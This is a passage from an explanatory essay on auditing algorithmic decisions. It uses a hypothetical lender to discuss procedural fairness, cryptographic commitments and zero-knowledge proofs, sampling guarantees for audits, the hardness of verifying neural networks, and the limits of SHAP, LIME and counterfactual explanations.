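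The theorems also do not show how large the improvement is, and it could be tiny. They apply to leaving information out, which is only one way to make a model readable. This is how a three-rule model like the one Rudin favours for predicting re-arrest becomes readable, but it is mostly not how Caruana's pneumonia model does, since that model uses all 46 inputs. An opaque model would have the same problem if nobody had collected the payment records.

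### Equal outcomes and unequal reasoning

A model may produce equal results for two groups but reach them in different ways. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call this "procedural bias" in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other.

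Suppose a lender starts every applicant with 50 points and requires 60 for a loan. An applicant from group A gains 25 points for income and loses 5 for debt, for a total of 70. An applicant from group B with the same income and debt gains 20 and loses 9, for a total of 61. If both applicants' debts double and the penalties double with them, the applicant from group A will have 65 points and still get a loan, while the applicant from group B will have 52 and be refused. The lender's approval and error rates could still match across the groups if differences among other applicants offset this disparity.

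Popoola and Sheppard define fair reasoning as the condition that, among people with the same relevant features, explanations follow the same pattern in both groups:

P(explanation | relevant features, A) = P(explanation | relevant features, B).

They report that Wang, Huang and Yao tested a measure of this kind on eight datasets and found that a model could be fair in its outcomes only, in its reasoning only, in both or in neither. They also ran their own experiment on COMPAS data. Training a model only for fair outcomes increased the disparity in its explanations by 14%, while training it for fairness in both outcomes and explanations reduced that disparity by 24%.

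This partly revives the case for explanations, but the definition is also one more formal property that somebody can state and test. To compute one measure, EDiff, an auditor enters each applicant's file twice, once as a member of each group, and adds up the differences in the SHAP values. In the example with points, the auditor would not need SHAP, because changing the group on the file would change the score from 70 to 61, which shows that the model uses group membership. If no possible file got a different score after such a change, the recorded group could not change any applicant's decision.

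Proxy features make the property much harder to state. If the model's inputs include postcode but not group, changing the group on the file will not change the output. Popoola and Sheppard therefore count only features that are relevant to the task and are not proxies. But they list credit history as a possible proxy, and few lenders would agree that it is irrelevant to a loan. Deciding which features are legitimate is a moral judgement, like choosing between equal error rates and equal precision. The postcode rule applies the same reasoning to everyone from the north, so if postcode counts as relevant, the 50-point gap does not violate the condition.

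Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify fair reasoning, because a method that uses only a model's outputs can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one built to look fair when tested. They expect readable models such as scorecards to do better. Explanations are still useful for noticing an asymmetry nobody had thought to test for, like the rule about red sports cars, and an auditor can then test for it directly.

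Some of Popoola and Sheppard's proposals are harder to turn into tests. One is that acting on an explanation should be similarly difficult for each group, since "increase your income by $15,000" may be realistic advice for one applicant and useless to another. Researchers can estimate that difficulty, but Popoola and Sheppard know of no existing metric for another proposal, that people in every group should be equally able to understand, contest and act on explanations.

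### What formal measures leave out

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that calling a model fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to the courts, workplaces and other institutions in which people use models. Adding more properties to the list would not resolve this objection.

One of their examples is a risk score with a guarantee about racial disparities. Judges follow the score only some of the time, so the guarantee may not hold for the decisions they make. The same could happen at the lender. Suppose its model approves 80% of the good borrowers in each group, and loan officers then approve 60 of the good borrowers it refused in group A but none in group B. The lender now approves 90% of the good borrowers in A and 80% of those in B, although the model has not changed.

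Selbst and colleagues also argue that formulas miss three features of fairness. Fairness is procedural, in that firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is the same. It is contextual, because people need to know a society's history to tell a harmless distinction from a wrongful one. It is contestable, because laws and norms change through politics, and building one definition into software favors one side of a political dispute. A measure can also change what an institution values. Risk scores estimate how dangerous someone is, which relates to only one of at least seven traditional purposes of punishment, and judges who see the score may give that purpose more weight.

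The loan officer problem is a reason to measure more, since the lender could compare the final decisions instead of the model's recommendations. Selbst and colleagues want designers to include the people around a model in their analysis, and they say avoiding this trap does not necessarily mean rejecting mathematics. Contestability is a deeper problem, because nobody writing a formula today can anticipate how people will understand discrimination in 30 years. But if the formula is public, people at least have something definite to contest. The public argument about COMPAS began when ProPublica calculated the tool's error rates.

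Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks formal analysis brings valuable rigour to decisions about values. He objects that people read too much into it. A conflict between two properties of a model is not necessarily a conflict between the values behind them, and giving up some of one property can promote both values. Suppose the lender's debt collectors used to pursue late payers in group B sooner than those in group A, so the records exaggerate group B's defaults. A constraint that narrowed the gap in approval rates might make the model less accurate on those records but more accurate about who would repay if the lender treated everyone alike. Someone would have to know about the debt collectors to see this, and they couldn't learn about them from the formula or the model.

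American employment law uses a measure without treating it as a complete definition of fairness. As Selbst and colleagues explain, the 80% guideline is only the first step. The employer can then try to show that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the person complaining can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative. If lenders faced the same procedure, the postcode rule's 37.5% would be enough to start a case. The lender would then have to show how living in the north relates to repaying a loan, and a refused applicant who knew the rule could suggest using income and payment records instead.

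## What a certificate proves and what it leaves out

If the lender published its postcode rule, a northern applicant who was refused would know that something had gone wrong. But most scoring rules are too complicated for applicants to apply themselves, and lenders keep many of them secret. An applicant refused under such a rule can't tell whether the lender followed it or someone at the firm disliked her name.

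*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) argues that publishing a program's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to settle such doubts. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may show only how the program learns a rule from data, not the rule itself. The applicant would also have to trust that the lender ran the code it published. Publishing the code can also do harm, since tax cheats could learn which warning signs to avoid.

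It may not be necessary because a lender can prove some things about a secret rule without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues concentrate on "procedural regularity", which means that an institution applied the same announced set of rules to everyone. They break this down into four requirements:

- The institution used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed the rule before it knew who the particular applicants would be.
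- Anyone who has the rule and an applicant's file can reproduce the decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choices.

### Sealing the rule in advance

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope left in public view. The lender's computer combines the rule with a long random number, called the opening key, to produce a short string of characters, which the lender publishes. A secure commitment is "hiding", so nobody can learn the rule from the string, and "binding", so the lender cannot later open it to reveal a different rule (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). The random key matters most for secrets with few possible values. A loan decision is either "yes" or "no", so without a key anyone could compute both strings and see which one the lender published.

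A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard illustration uses two balls that differ only in colour. To convince a colour-blind friend that they differ, you let him hide them behind his back, swap them or not, and show them to you again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After enough rounds your friend is convinced, but he never learns which ball is which colour. Proofs about computer programs use mathematics to do the same, and in some versions a lender can publish a single proof that anyone can check.

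With these tools, the lender could proceed as follows:

1. Before it accepts applications, it publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. It applies the rule to each applicant's file and makes a decision.
3. It publishes commitments to the file and the decision, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed file, gives the committed decision.
4. If an applicant disputes the result, a court or regulator can order the lender to open the commitments, and can check that the rule and file match what the lender published.

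The public can check the third step without seeing the rule or anyone's income. A lender could publish a meaningless string in the first step, but it could not produce a valid proof from it. If the lender refused to open a commitment, a court could assume that the contents would hurt the lender's case.

The proof can also cover some properties of the rule. For example, the lender's program could compute each decision a second time with the applicant's sex reversed, and the proof could show that the two results always match. This test would still not detect the use of features that act as proxies for sex.

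Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the lottery the United States uses to grant about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials rig it, and winners may face reprisals at home from people who think they secretly helped the American government. Publishing the code would not help, because the program draws new random numbers each time, so nobody can repeat the original draw. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program derive all its random choices from one starting number, the "seed", so that an overseer could replay the lottery. The seed would combine numbers from several sources, such as a public ceremony and a value the government had committed to beforehand, so that officials could not choose it. It would still be difficult to prove that officials had not added fake entries and saved those places for their friends.

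The method has to be part of a system's design from the start. A lender that recorded no commitments last year cannot use the method now to prove which rule it applied then.

### False accusations

Kroll set out a detailed version of the protocol in a doctoral thesis but checked its security only informally. In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) report that later analysis found a serious flaw that let any applicant falsely accuse the authority of cheating. Suppose someone applied with an income of £21,000, was refused, and then claimed to have written £31,000. The lender would have its own commitment to the income it received, but nothing from the applicant to show that she had sent that figure.

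Künnemann and colleagues repaired this with digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The applicant signs a commitment to her own file and the lender signs its reply, so neither can later deny what they sent. They also designed a second repair, in which the lender's zero-knowledge proof has to use the applicant's own commitment. They used software to prove that both versions correctly identify who cheated, which took about an hour and a half for one and half an hour for the other.

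The repair would also help the woman whose income a clerk mistyped. If she had committed to £31,000, the lender could not have produced a valid proof for a decision based on £13,000. Under the original protocol, the lender could have produced a valid proof that it had applied its rule correctly, even though it had used the wrong income.

The lender can still stall by never finishing the process, and whoever judges a complaint sometimes needs an outside source to determine whether the result was correct. Künnemann and colleagues also left out random choices, so their proof does not cover lotteries. By "accountability" they mean only the ability to identify whose misconduct caused a violation. In Bovens's sense, someone must also be able to demand a justification and impose consequences.

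### What a sample can guarantee

The campaign group wants to know how the lender's rule treats the two ethnic groups, which consistent application does not settle. An auditor can estimate this by running the model on a random sample from each group. Suppose each sample contains 1,000 fresh cases. The approval rates in the samples will probably differ a little from the true rates, meaning those the auditor would find by testing everyone in the population. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a large error is. For n independent cases and a margin δ,

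P(the sample rate is wrong by at least δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

To be 95% confident about both groups at once, the auditor can allow a 2.5% risk of error for each. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 gives

δ = √(ln 80 / 2n).

With 1,000 cases, δ is about 0.047, so each sample's approval rate is within 4.7 percentage points of the true rate. The two errors may go in opposite directions, so the gap between the groups is known only to within 9.4 points. If the model approved 56% of the sampled cases from group A and 54% from group B, the true gap could be as large as 11.4 points in favour of A or 7.4 points in favour of B. Even if the samples showed no gap, the auditor could not use this calculation to certify that the true gap is at most five points.

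To know the gap to within 2 points, the auditor must estimate each rate to within 1 point, which takes about 21,900 cases per group. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any approval rate and any sample size. With the approximate formula pollsters use, 1,000 cases per group would give a margin of about 4.4 points on the gap, and a 2-point margin would take about 4,800 per group.

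If the campaign group cares about equal treatment of good borrowers, the samples shrink. Only about 600 of the 1,000 people from A and 400 of those from B would repay, so the cautious margin on the gap grows to 13.4 points. A real lender also doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid, so the auditor may not know whom to count.

A lender with too large a gap may also pass by luck. At 95% confidence, this could happen in up to one audit in 20. If the lender could request repeated audits and publish only the best result, 14 attempts might give it an even chance of getting a certificate it did not deserve.

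The calculation also assumes that the sample is independent of the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that certificates based on audit data known in advance may not hold on new cases. They propose making the audit data independent of both the model and its training data. After the lender commits to its finished model, the auditor draws fresh cases at random from the population the certificate is meant to cover. The lender then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the standard on those cases. It can later prove to each applicant that the same model made her decision, so it can't switch models unnoticed.

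Luck and colleagues also show how to allow for chance. Suppose a model should make errors in at most 10% of cases. An auditor who tests it on a sample of 10,000 cases could accept it if it makes errors in at most 12% of them. A model that meets the 10% standard would then fail at most one audit in 1,000, and a model with a true error rate above 14% would pass at most one in 1,000.

Once the lender has seen the audit cases, the auditor cannot safely reuse them for the lender's next model. The auditor has to collect new cases regularly, use more cryptography to hide the old ones during the audit, or monitor the model continuously on real applicants. These measures make certification more expensive, but without them a certificate may be worth very little. The method also does not extend easily to promises about training, such as differential privacy, because the lender supplies the training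 data.

### Proofs about neural networks

A model that passes a sampling test may still fail badly in rare cases. To rule this out for every input of a certain kind, someone has to prove something about the model itself. Research on such proofs for neural networks has concentrated on "local robustness", which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) define in *The CAISAR Platform*. A model f is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if

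for every input x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, so the property means no change smaller than ε can alter the decision. For a self-driving car, it might guarantee that slightly changing each pixel's brightness in one photograph would not make the model mistake a stop sign for something else.

A certified decision may still be wrong. An auditor might correctly prove that the lender would have refused the woman with the mistyped income at any figure between £12,000 and £14,000, when she actually earns £31,000. A lender also wouldn't want local robustness for every possible applicant. If no small change ever altered a decision, no series of small changes could either, so a model that takes inputs such as income on a continuous scale would have to give everyone the same answer.

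To check local robustness, the auditor must determine whether any input near x leads to a different decision. This is a "reachability" problem, which means determining whether any input in one set can produce an output in another. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the auditor knew which units would output zero, the rest of the network would reduce to weighted sums, and the problem would be easy. But each unit has two possible states, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

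Probably no method is fast for every network, though some may be better than trying every combination. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs flaws in earlier proofs that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete. NP-completeness means that if a bad input exists, there is evidence of it that can be checked quickly. It also means that a fast general method for finding one would give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody has found any.

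One of those problems is to find yes-or-no answers that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. A network can compute one such expression for each condition and add them up, with some extra units to check that every input is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether the total can reach the number of conditions is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. So anyone with a fast way to check every network could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the problem is already this hard for networks with a single layer.

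An approximate answer can be just as hard to find. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that for some narrow networks that run repeatedly, even estimating the worst output to within a fixed error is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that checking networks that use rounded numbers, as real computers do, can be harder still, and that for some kinds of network no program can answer every verification question.

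These results concern the worst cases, and Alberti and colleagues say that the best tools can handle increasingly large networks. Some tools save time by calculating a range that must contain the output. If the whole range is above the lender's cut-off, the tool has proved that the model approves every applicant in the set. If the range crosses the cut-off, the tool has proved nothing either way. (Another approach is to build proofs from an understanding of a network's internal structure.)

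Even with faster tools, someone would still have to specify what to prove. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so Alberti and colleagues consider a full specification for images or text often impractical, if not impossible. Local robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the model give consistent outputs for similar inputs.

Even when people can state a richer property, the usual tools may not accept it. The standard language for these tools lets a user specify only a range for each input and simple limits on the outputs. A user can express "the model approves everyone who earns over £50,000 and has no debts", but not "two applicants who differ only in their ethnic group get the same score", because the second property compares two runs of the model. Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR partly to overcome such limits. It combines several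 networks and the conditions on them into one larger network that existing tools can check. In one example, a user asks for a proof that the outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 on every allowed input.

A proof can also apply to something slightly different from the system in use. Lenders often rescale data before feeding it to a network, for example by dividing incomes by £100,000. An ε of 0.01 then represents £1,000. If an engineer changed the divisor to £200,000, the same ε would represent £2,000, and the old certificate would no longer describe the lender's system, even if the network stayed the same. Alberti and colleagues also point out that most tools assume exact arithmetic, while networks compute with rounded numbers.

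### Why ordinary software is easier

Proofs about ordinary programs have recently become much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

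The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. In the process it found hundreds of bugs the tests had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 specified starting points and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

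The proofs run to about 180 million lines, so nobody will read them all, but people can rely on them because a separate program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. People can therefore accept the proofs without trusting Claude or understanding how it found them, though someone still has to understand the statement it proved.

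That statement may be modest. A program that ignored its input and always printed "0" would never crash, so it could pass the same kind of test. In one case, Anthropic's project went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program that compresses data, follows the published standard for the format. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering the complete execution of a Linux program on the more common x86 processors. Because the proof concerns the final machine code, its users don't have to assume that the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, made no mistakes.

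"Never crash" is a useful goal for almost any program, and engineers had already written the tests that define it. But a lender's neural network hardly ever crashes, and people worry instead that its scores are wrong or unfair. The compression program had a published standard to meet, whereas no standard specifies the correct score for each loan applicant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues similarly that, for ordinary software, as proofs take less effort, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. AI can now write the proof that a lender's software applies the postcode rule correctly, but the proof will not make the rule any fairer.

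### Who chose the rule and who answers for it

Suppose the lender commits to its postcode rule in January, applies it to all 2,000 applicants and publishes a valid proof for each decision. A refused applicant can be sure that the lender fixed the rule before she applied, used the file she sent and treated her like everyone else from the south. An auditor could also use a sample to estimate the gap between groups reliably. These facts are useful, and an explanation of the rule would not have established any of them. But she still does not know who decided that living in the north should matter, why they decided it, or who will compensate her if the rule is unlawful.

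Kroll and colleagues accept that a proof of correctness shows only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be unlawful or bad policy. They want certificates to preserve evidence so that courts and regulators can review decisions later. If the applicant sues, for example, the lender cannot replace the postcode rule with a more respectable one before the judge sees it.

Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, makes the same distinction between technical tools, which collect evidence, and legal processes, which decide what should follow from it. But he is less satisfied with proofs that an institution complied with its own rules. Whoever designs a system has great power over what counts as misbehaviour, so the people subject to it need to be able to challenge the rules themselves. That is difficult while the rules are sealed.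 An applicant who knows only that the lender applied a secret rule consistently has no reason to suspect that it depends on postcodes, and may never ask a court to unseal it.

One of Hicks's examples is the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after its accounting software, Horizon, wrongly showed that money was missing. A proof that every branch had the same software would not have helped them, because the software was faulty. They needed records of how Horizon had reached its totals, and courts willing to doubt it.

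Even good evidence helps only if someone can act on it. Hicks describes the public logs that now record which companies have vouched for the identity of which websites. Anyone can inspect these logs, but in practice only the makers of web browsers can punish a company that misbehaves, by refusing to trust it. The penalty can be severe. DigiNotar, one such company, went bankrupt soon after attackers broke into its systems and issued false credentials, which led browser makers to stop trusting it. This protected users from future harm but did not compensate people the false credentials had already harmed.

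## What explanations can tell an auditor

Suppose a regulator suspects that the lender's secret rule depends on where people live, and sends an auditor to find out. The auditor isn't allowed to read the rule, but can submit invented applications and see which ones the lender would approve. The lender also offers to explain each decision. The explanations are useful to the extent that the auditor can learn more from them than from the decisions alone.

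*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) frames this as a mathematical question. The auditor knows what type of model a company uses but not its details. The auditor submits one case at a time, and the company returns the model's decision and an explanation of an agreed kind. The auditor then stops or submits another case. The auditor aims to answer a yes-or-no question about the model with as few cases as possible.

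The question has to concern a "testable" property, meaning one that two models must share if they make the same decision in every possible case. One example is whether the area where people live ever changes a decision. Whether the lender trained the model on stolen data isn't testable, because a model trained on other data could make exactly the same decisions. Anything explanations reveal about a testable property could therefore be learned from the full set of decisions, so explanations can only reduce the number of queries the auditor needs.

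### Finding out whether an input matters

Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the area. If the two decisions in any pair differ, the area matters. Let ε be the share of all such pairs that get different decisions. The chance that n random pairs all miss the effect is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, the auditor needs about

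n = (1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

pairs. If the area changes the decision in 1% of pairs and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing this, that is 100 × ln 20, or about 300 pairs. This method works for any model, but it is slow for rare effects. If the area mattered in only one pair in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 pairs.

Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is enough if the model is linear and the company gives truthful counterfactual explanations. For example, suppose the lender approves an applicant if this score is above zero:

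2 × income + 0 × area rating − 1 × debts − 1.

Income and debts are in tens of thousands of pounds, and the area rating comes from the postcode. The auditor doesn't know these numbers. She submits an applicant with an income of £30,000, an area rating of 5 and debts of £10,000, or (3, 5, 1). The score is 6 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the lender approves.

The counterfactual in this framework is the nearest case, in straight-line distance, that would get the opposite decision. The shortest route to the boundary between approval and refusal runs parallel to the weights (2, 0, −1). To find how far to go, divide the score by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 4/5 = 0.8. The nearest boundary point is therefore

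(3, 5, 1) − 0.8 × (2, 0, −1) = (1.4, 5, 1.8).

The lender would start to refuse this applicant at an income of £14,000 and debts of £18,000, with the same area rating. If the area rating had any weight, the smallest change that leads to refusal would have included a change in that rating. The auditor can conclude that its weight is zero, without the 5% risk of error that remained after 300 pairs.

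She has also learned the lender's whole rule, which is much more than she asked for. Income fell by 1.6 and debts rose by 0.8, so income counts twice as much as debts, in the opposite direction. At the boundary, twice the income minus the debts is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, so the lender must approve everyone for whom this figure is above 1. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that efficient audits can conflict with a company's wish for secrecy, and here the auditor has learned as much as if the lender had published its weights.

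What an auditor can infer from a counterfactual explanation depends on its type. Lenders may prefer explanations that change only one input, because they are easier to understand. For example, a lender might truthfully tell an approved applicant, "We would have refused you if your income had been just under £10,000." This explanation leaves debts unchanged, but debts also affect the decision, so an auditor would be wrong to treat every unchanged input as irrelevant. Even a weight of zero on a protected attribute would not show that the groups get equal outcomes, since other inputs may act as proxies for it.

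### Anchors and decision trees

Other explanations save fewer queries. An "anchor" describes a range of cases around the applicant in which most or all get the same decision, such as "We approve people who earn over £25,000 and owe less than £12,000". A truthful anchor may add nothing to what the auditor knows. If she knows that a lender has a secret minimum income and that it approved someone on £30,000, she can already infer that it approves everyone between £30,000 and £60,000.

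Yadav and colleagues find that, for linear models, an auditor using anchors needs a number of queries in the worst case comparable to learning the whole model without explanations, and that this number grows in proportion to the number of inputs. More typical anchors did better in their experiments. On an income dataset, an auditor who used them estimated the model's weights more accurately, with fewer than half as many queries as one who did not.

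For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. If the path includes the area, the auditor knows that the tree uses it. If not, she changes one of the values on the path to send the applicant down another branch. In the worst case she has to explore the entire tree, but on average she finishes much sooner. In a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit defaults, discovering that the tree used sex took 54 queries on average with explanations and 905 with random testing. Another tree had 4,196 nodes, but random testing found the relevant input after only nine queries on average, so explanations could not save many queries.

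### When the model may be complicated

The auditor could learn so much from one counterfactual partly because she already knew the model was linear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when she knows less. The paper starts with every model the auditor considers possible, discards those that do not fit the decision, and then discards those that do not fit the explanation. It calls the explanation informative if this last step narrows the range of decision patterns that the remaining models could produce on a random sample of other cases.

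By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Whatever the model decides on a finite sample of other cases, some sufficiently deep tree would make the same decisions and still have the SHAP values the auditor received. No finite number of explanations changes this. SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows a limit on the tree's depth, so lenders could make their explanations more useful by also disclosing how complicated their models are.

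Counterfactuals are informative about all the types of model considered, but only if they are the nearest ones. The auditor then knows that no smaller change would alter the decision, which is the same guarantee as local robustness. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the nearest. For a complicated model, the auditor then learns only how the lender would decide one more case, which she could have found out with one more query. Finding the nearest counterfactual can be difficult, and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the difficulty varies greatly between types of model and is often unknown.

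This standard is strict because it covers only what an auditor can rule out with certainty. Ordinary training may be very unlikely to produce a tree that fits the explanation but behaves bizarrely everywhere else. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future research, and accept that explanations can help with exploring data or finding bugs.

### The limits of feature attributions

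SHAP is one of several methods that give each input a number, called an attribution, for its part in a prediction. A higher income may not raise the score even if income has a positive attribution, and income can affect the score even if its attribution is zero, though people often assume otherwise.

Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly from £10,000 to £50,000, and an auditor asks about someone who earns £30,000. A model that uses only income might give everyone a 50% chance of repaying, a chance that rises steadily from 20% at the lowest income to 80% at the highest, or one that falls steadily from 80% to 20%. All three models give this applicant 50%, which is also their average prediction. Because income is the only input, SHAP assigns it the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average. That difference is zero for all three models, so the auditor can't tell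 from the SHAP value whether earning more would help the applicant, hurt them or do nothing.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.
- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

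SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Suppose the auditor uses the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with income near a particular case. She may use any test she likes, but in the worst case

P(she answers "rises" when it rises) + P(she answers "falls" when it falls) ≤ 1.

She could do equally well by tossing a coin.

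The theorem requires that the input vary continuously around the case and that some of the data used to calculate the average lie outside the range the auditor is asking about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple straight-line pieces outside it, as most neural networks are. One can then keep the model the same near the applicant and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. Linear models aren't flexible enough for this, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

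A worst-case theorem might not matter much for models people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

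One recommended approach is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. For example, an auditor might want to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a program, though it would be a lot of loan applications for a person to process.

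### Checking explanations from a lender who may lie

All these results assume that the explanations are truthful, but providers can often shape explanations so that an unfair model looks fair. If the lender answered every query with a different model from the one it uses for decisions, the auditor could not discover this from the answers. Cryptographic proofs can bind a lender to one model. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) extend such proofs to show that the lender calculated a LIME explanation by the agreed method, though a correctly calculated explanation may still be uninformative. For the neural networks they tested, the proofs took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

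A lender might also give true decisions with false explanations. The auditor can check an anchor by submitting cases from inside its range and counting how many get the promised decision. To estimate this share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 cases.

That is what it would take to check a single anchor, whereas the auditor needed only 300 pairs to investigate the area rating without explanations. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri therefore advise auditors not to use anchors if they expect to be lied to. Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, since the auditor can submit one and see whether the decision changes, but it is much harder to check that no nearer one exists.

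A campaign group would have a bigger problem, because it can't submit invented applications and can only collect decisions and explanations from real applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study this situation in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant together with a simple rule that should match the model there. LIME and anchors roughly fit this, but SHAP does not, because it doesn't specify a region. To check the rule, the group needs to see how the model treated other people in the same region.

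The number of cases an auditor needs provably grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few cases, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations.

Regions can be extremely small even when they sound large. Suppose each file contains 20 independent inputs and an explanation applies to half of the population on each one. The region then contains

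(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

people. If the group collected the files of all 2,000 applicants, there would be about a 0.2% chance of finding even one other person in a given applicant's region. To find 100 such people, it would need about 105 million files.

Real inputs are rarely independent, so real regions may contain more people than this. Short explanations are also much easier to check. If a rule mentioned only three of the inputs, its region would contain an eighth of the population, or about 250 of the 2,000 applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg agree that people can audit anchors for tables with few columns. But making a region larger can make its rule less accurate. In one example with d inputs, they prove that a linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is less than one person in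 a billion when there are 20 inputs.

They conclude that groups of users will often be unable to verify explanations, and that the only way forward is an auditor with more access to the model. An auditor who can submit invented cases can fill a small region with them, but she also has to know which cases are realistic. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can be impossible to estimate the average decision in each region reliably, even if the auditor knows the model completely, because the average depends on how common different kinds of people are. To check an anchor's claim that 95% of similar applicants get loans, she needs data about the applicants as well as access to the model.

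### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation can also be less accurate for one group even when nobody intends to mislead. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model approves people in the larger group if they score above 5, but those in the smaller group only above 6. LIME approximated the model with a single cut-off close to 5. The model would refuse someone in the smaller group who scored 5.8, but going by the explanation, that person would seem to qualify. Dai and colleagues also warn that an attribution of zero for a protected attribute doesn't rule out discrimination, because the method may have credited its effect to a related input.

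Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often the simple models used to explain another model agree with its predictions. They used four datasets, on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. When a neural network predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's simple models agreed with it 21.4 percentage points less often for the racial group with the lowest agreement than on average. When a neural network predicted who earned over $50,000, the rate of agreement differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women.

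The gaps were smaller on the other two datasets, where the same measures never exceeded 2.4 points for LIME. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, but it did when it used only some of them, which people often prefer for simplicity. Retraining LIME to concentrate on its mistakes reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

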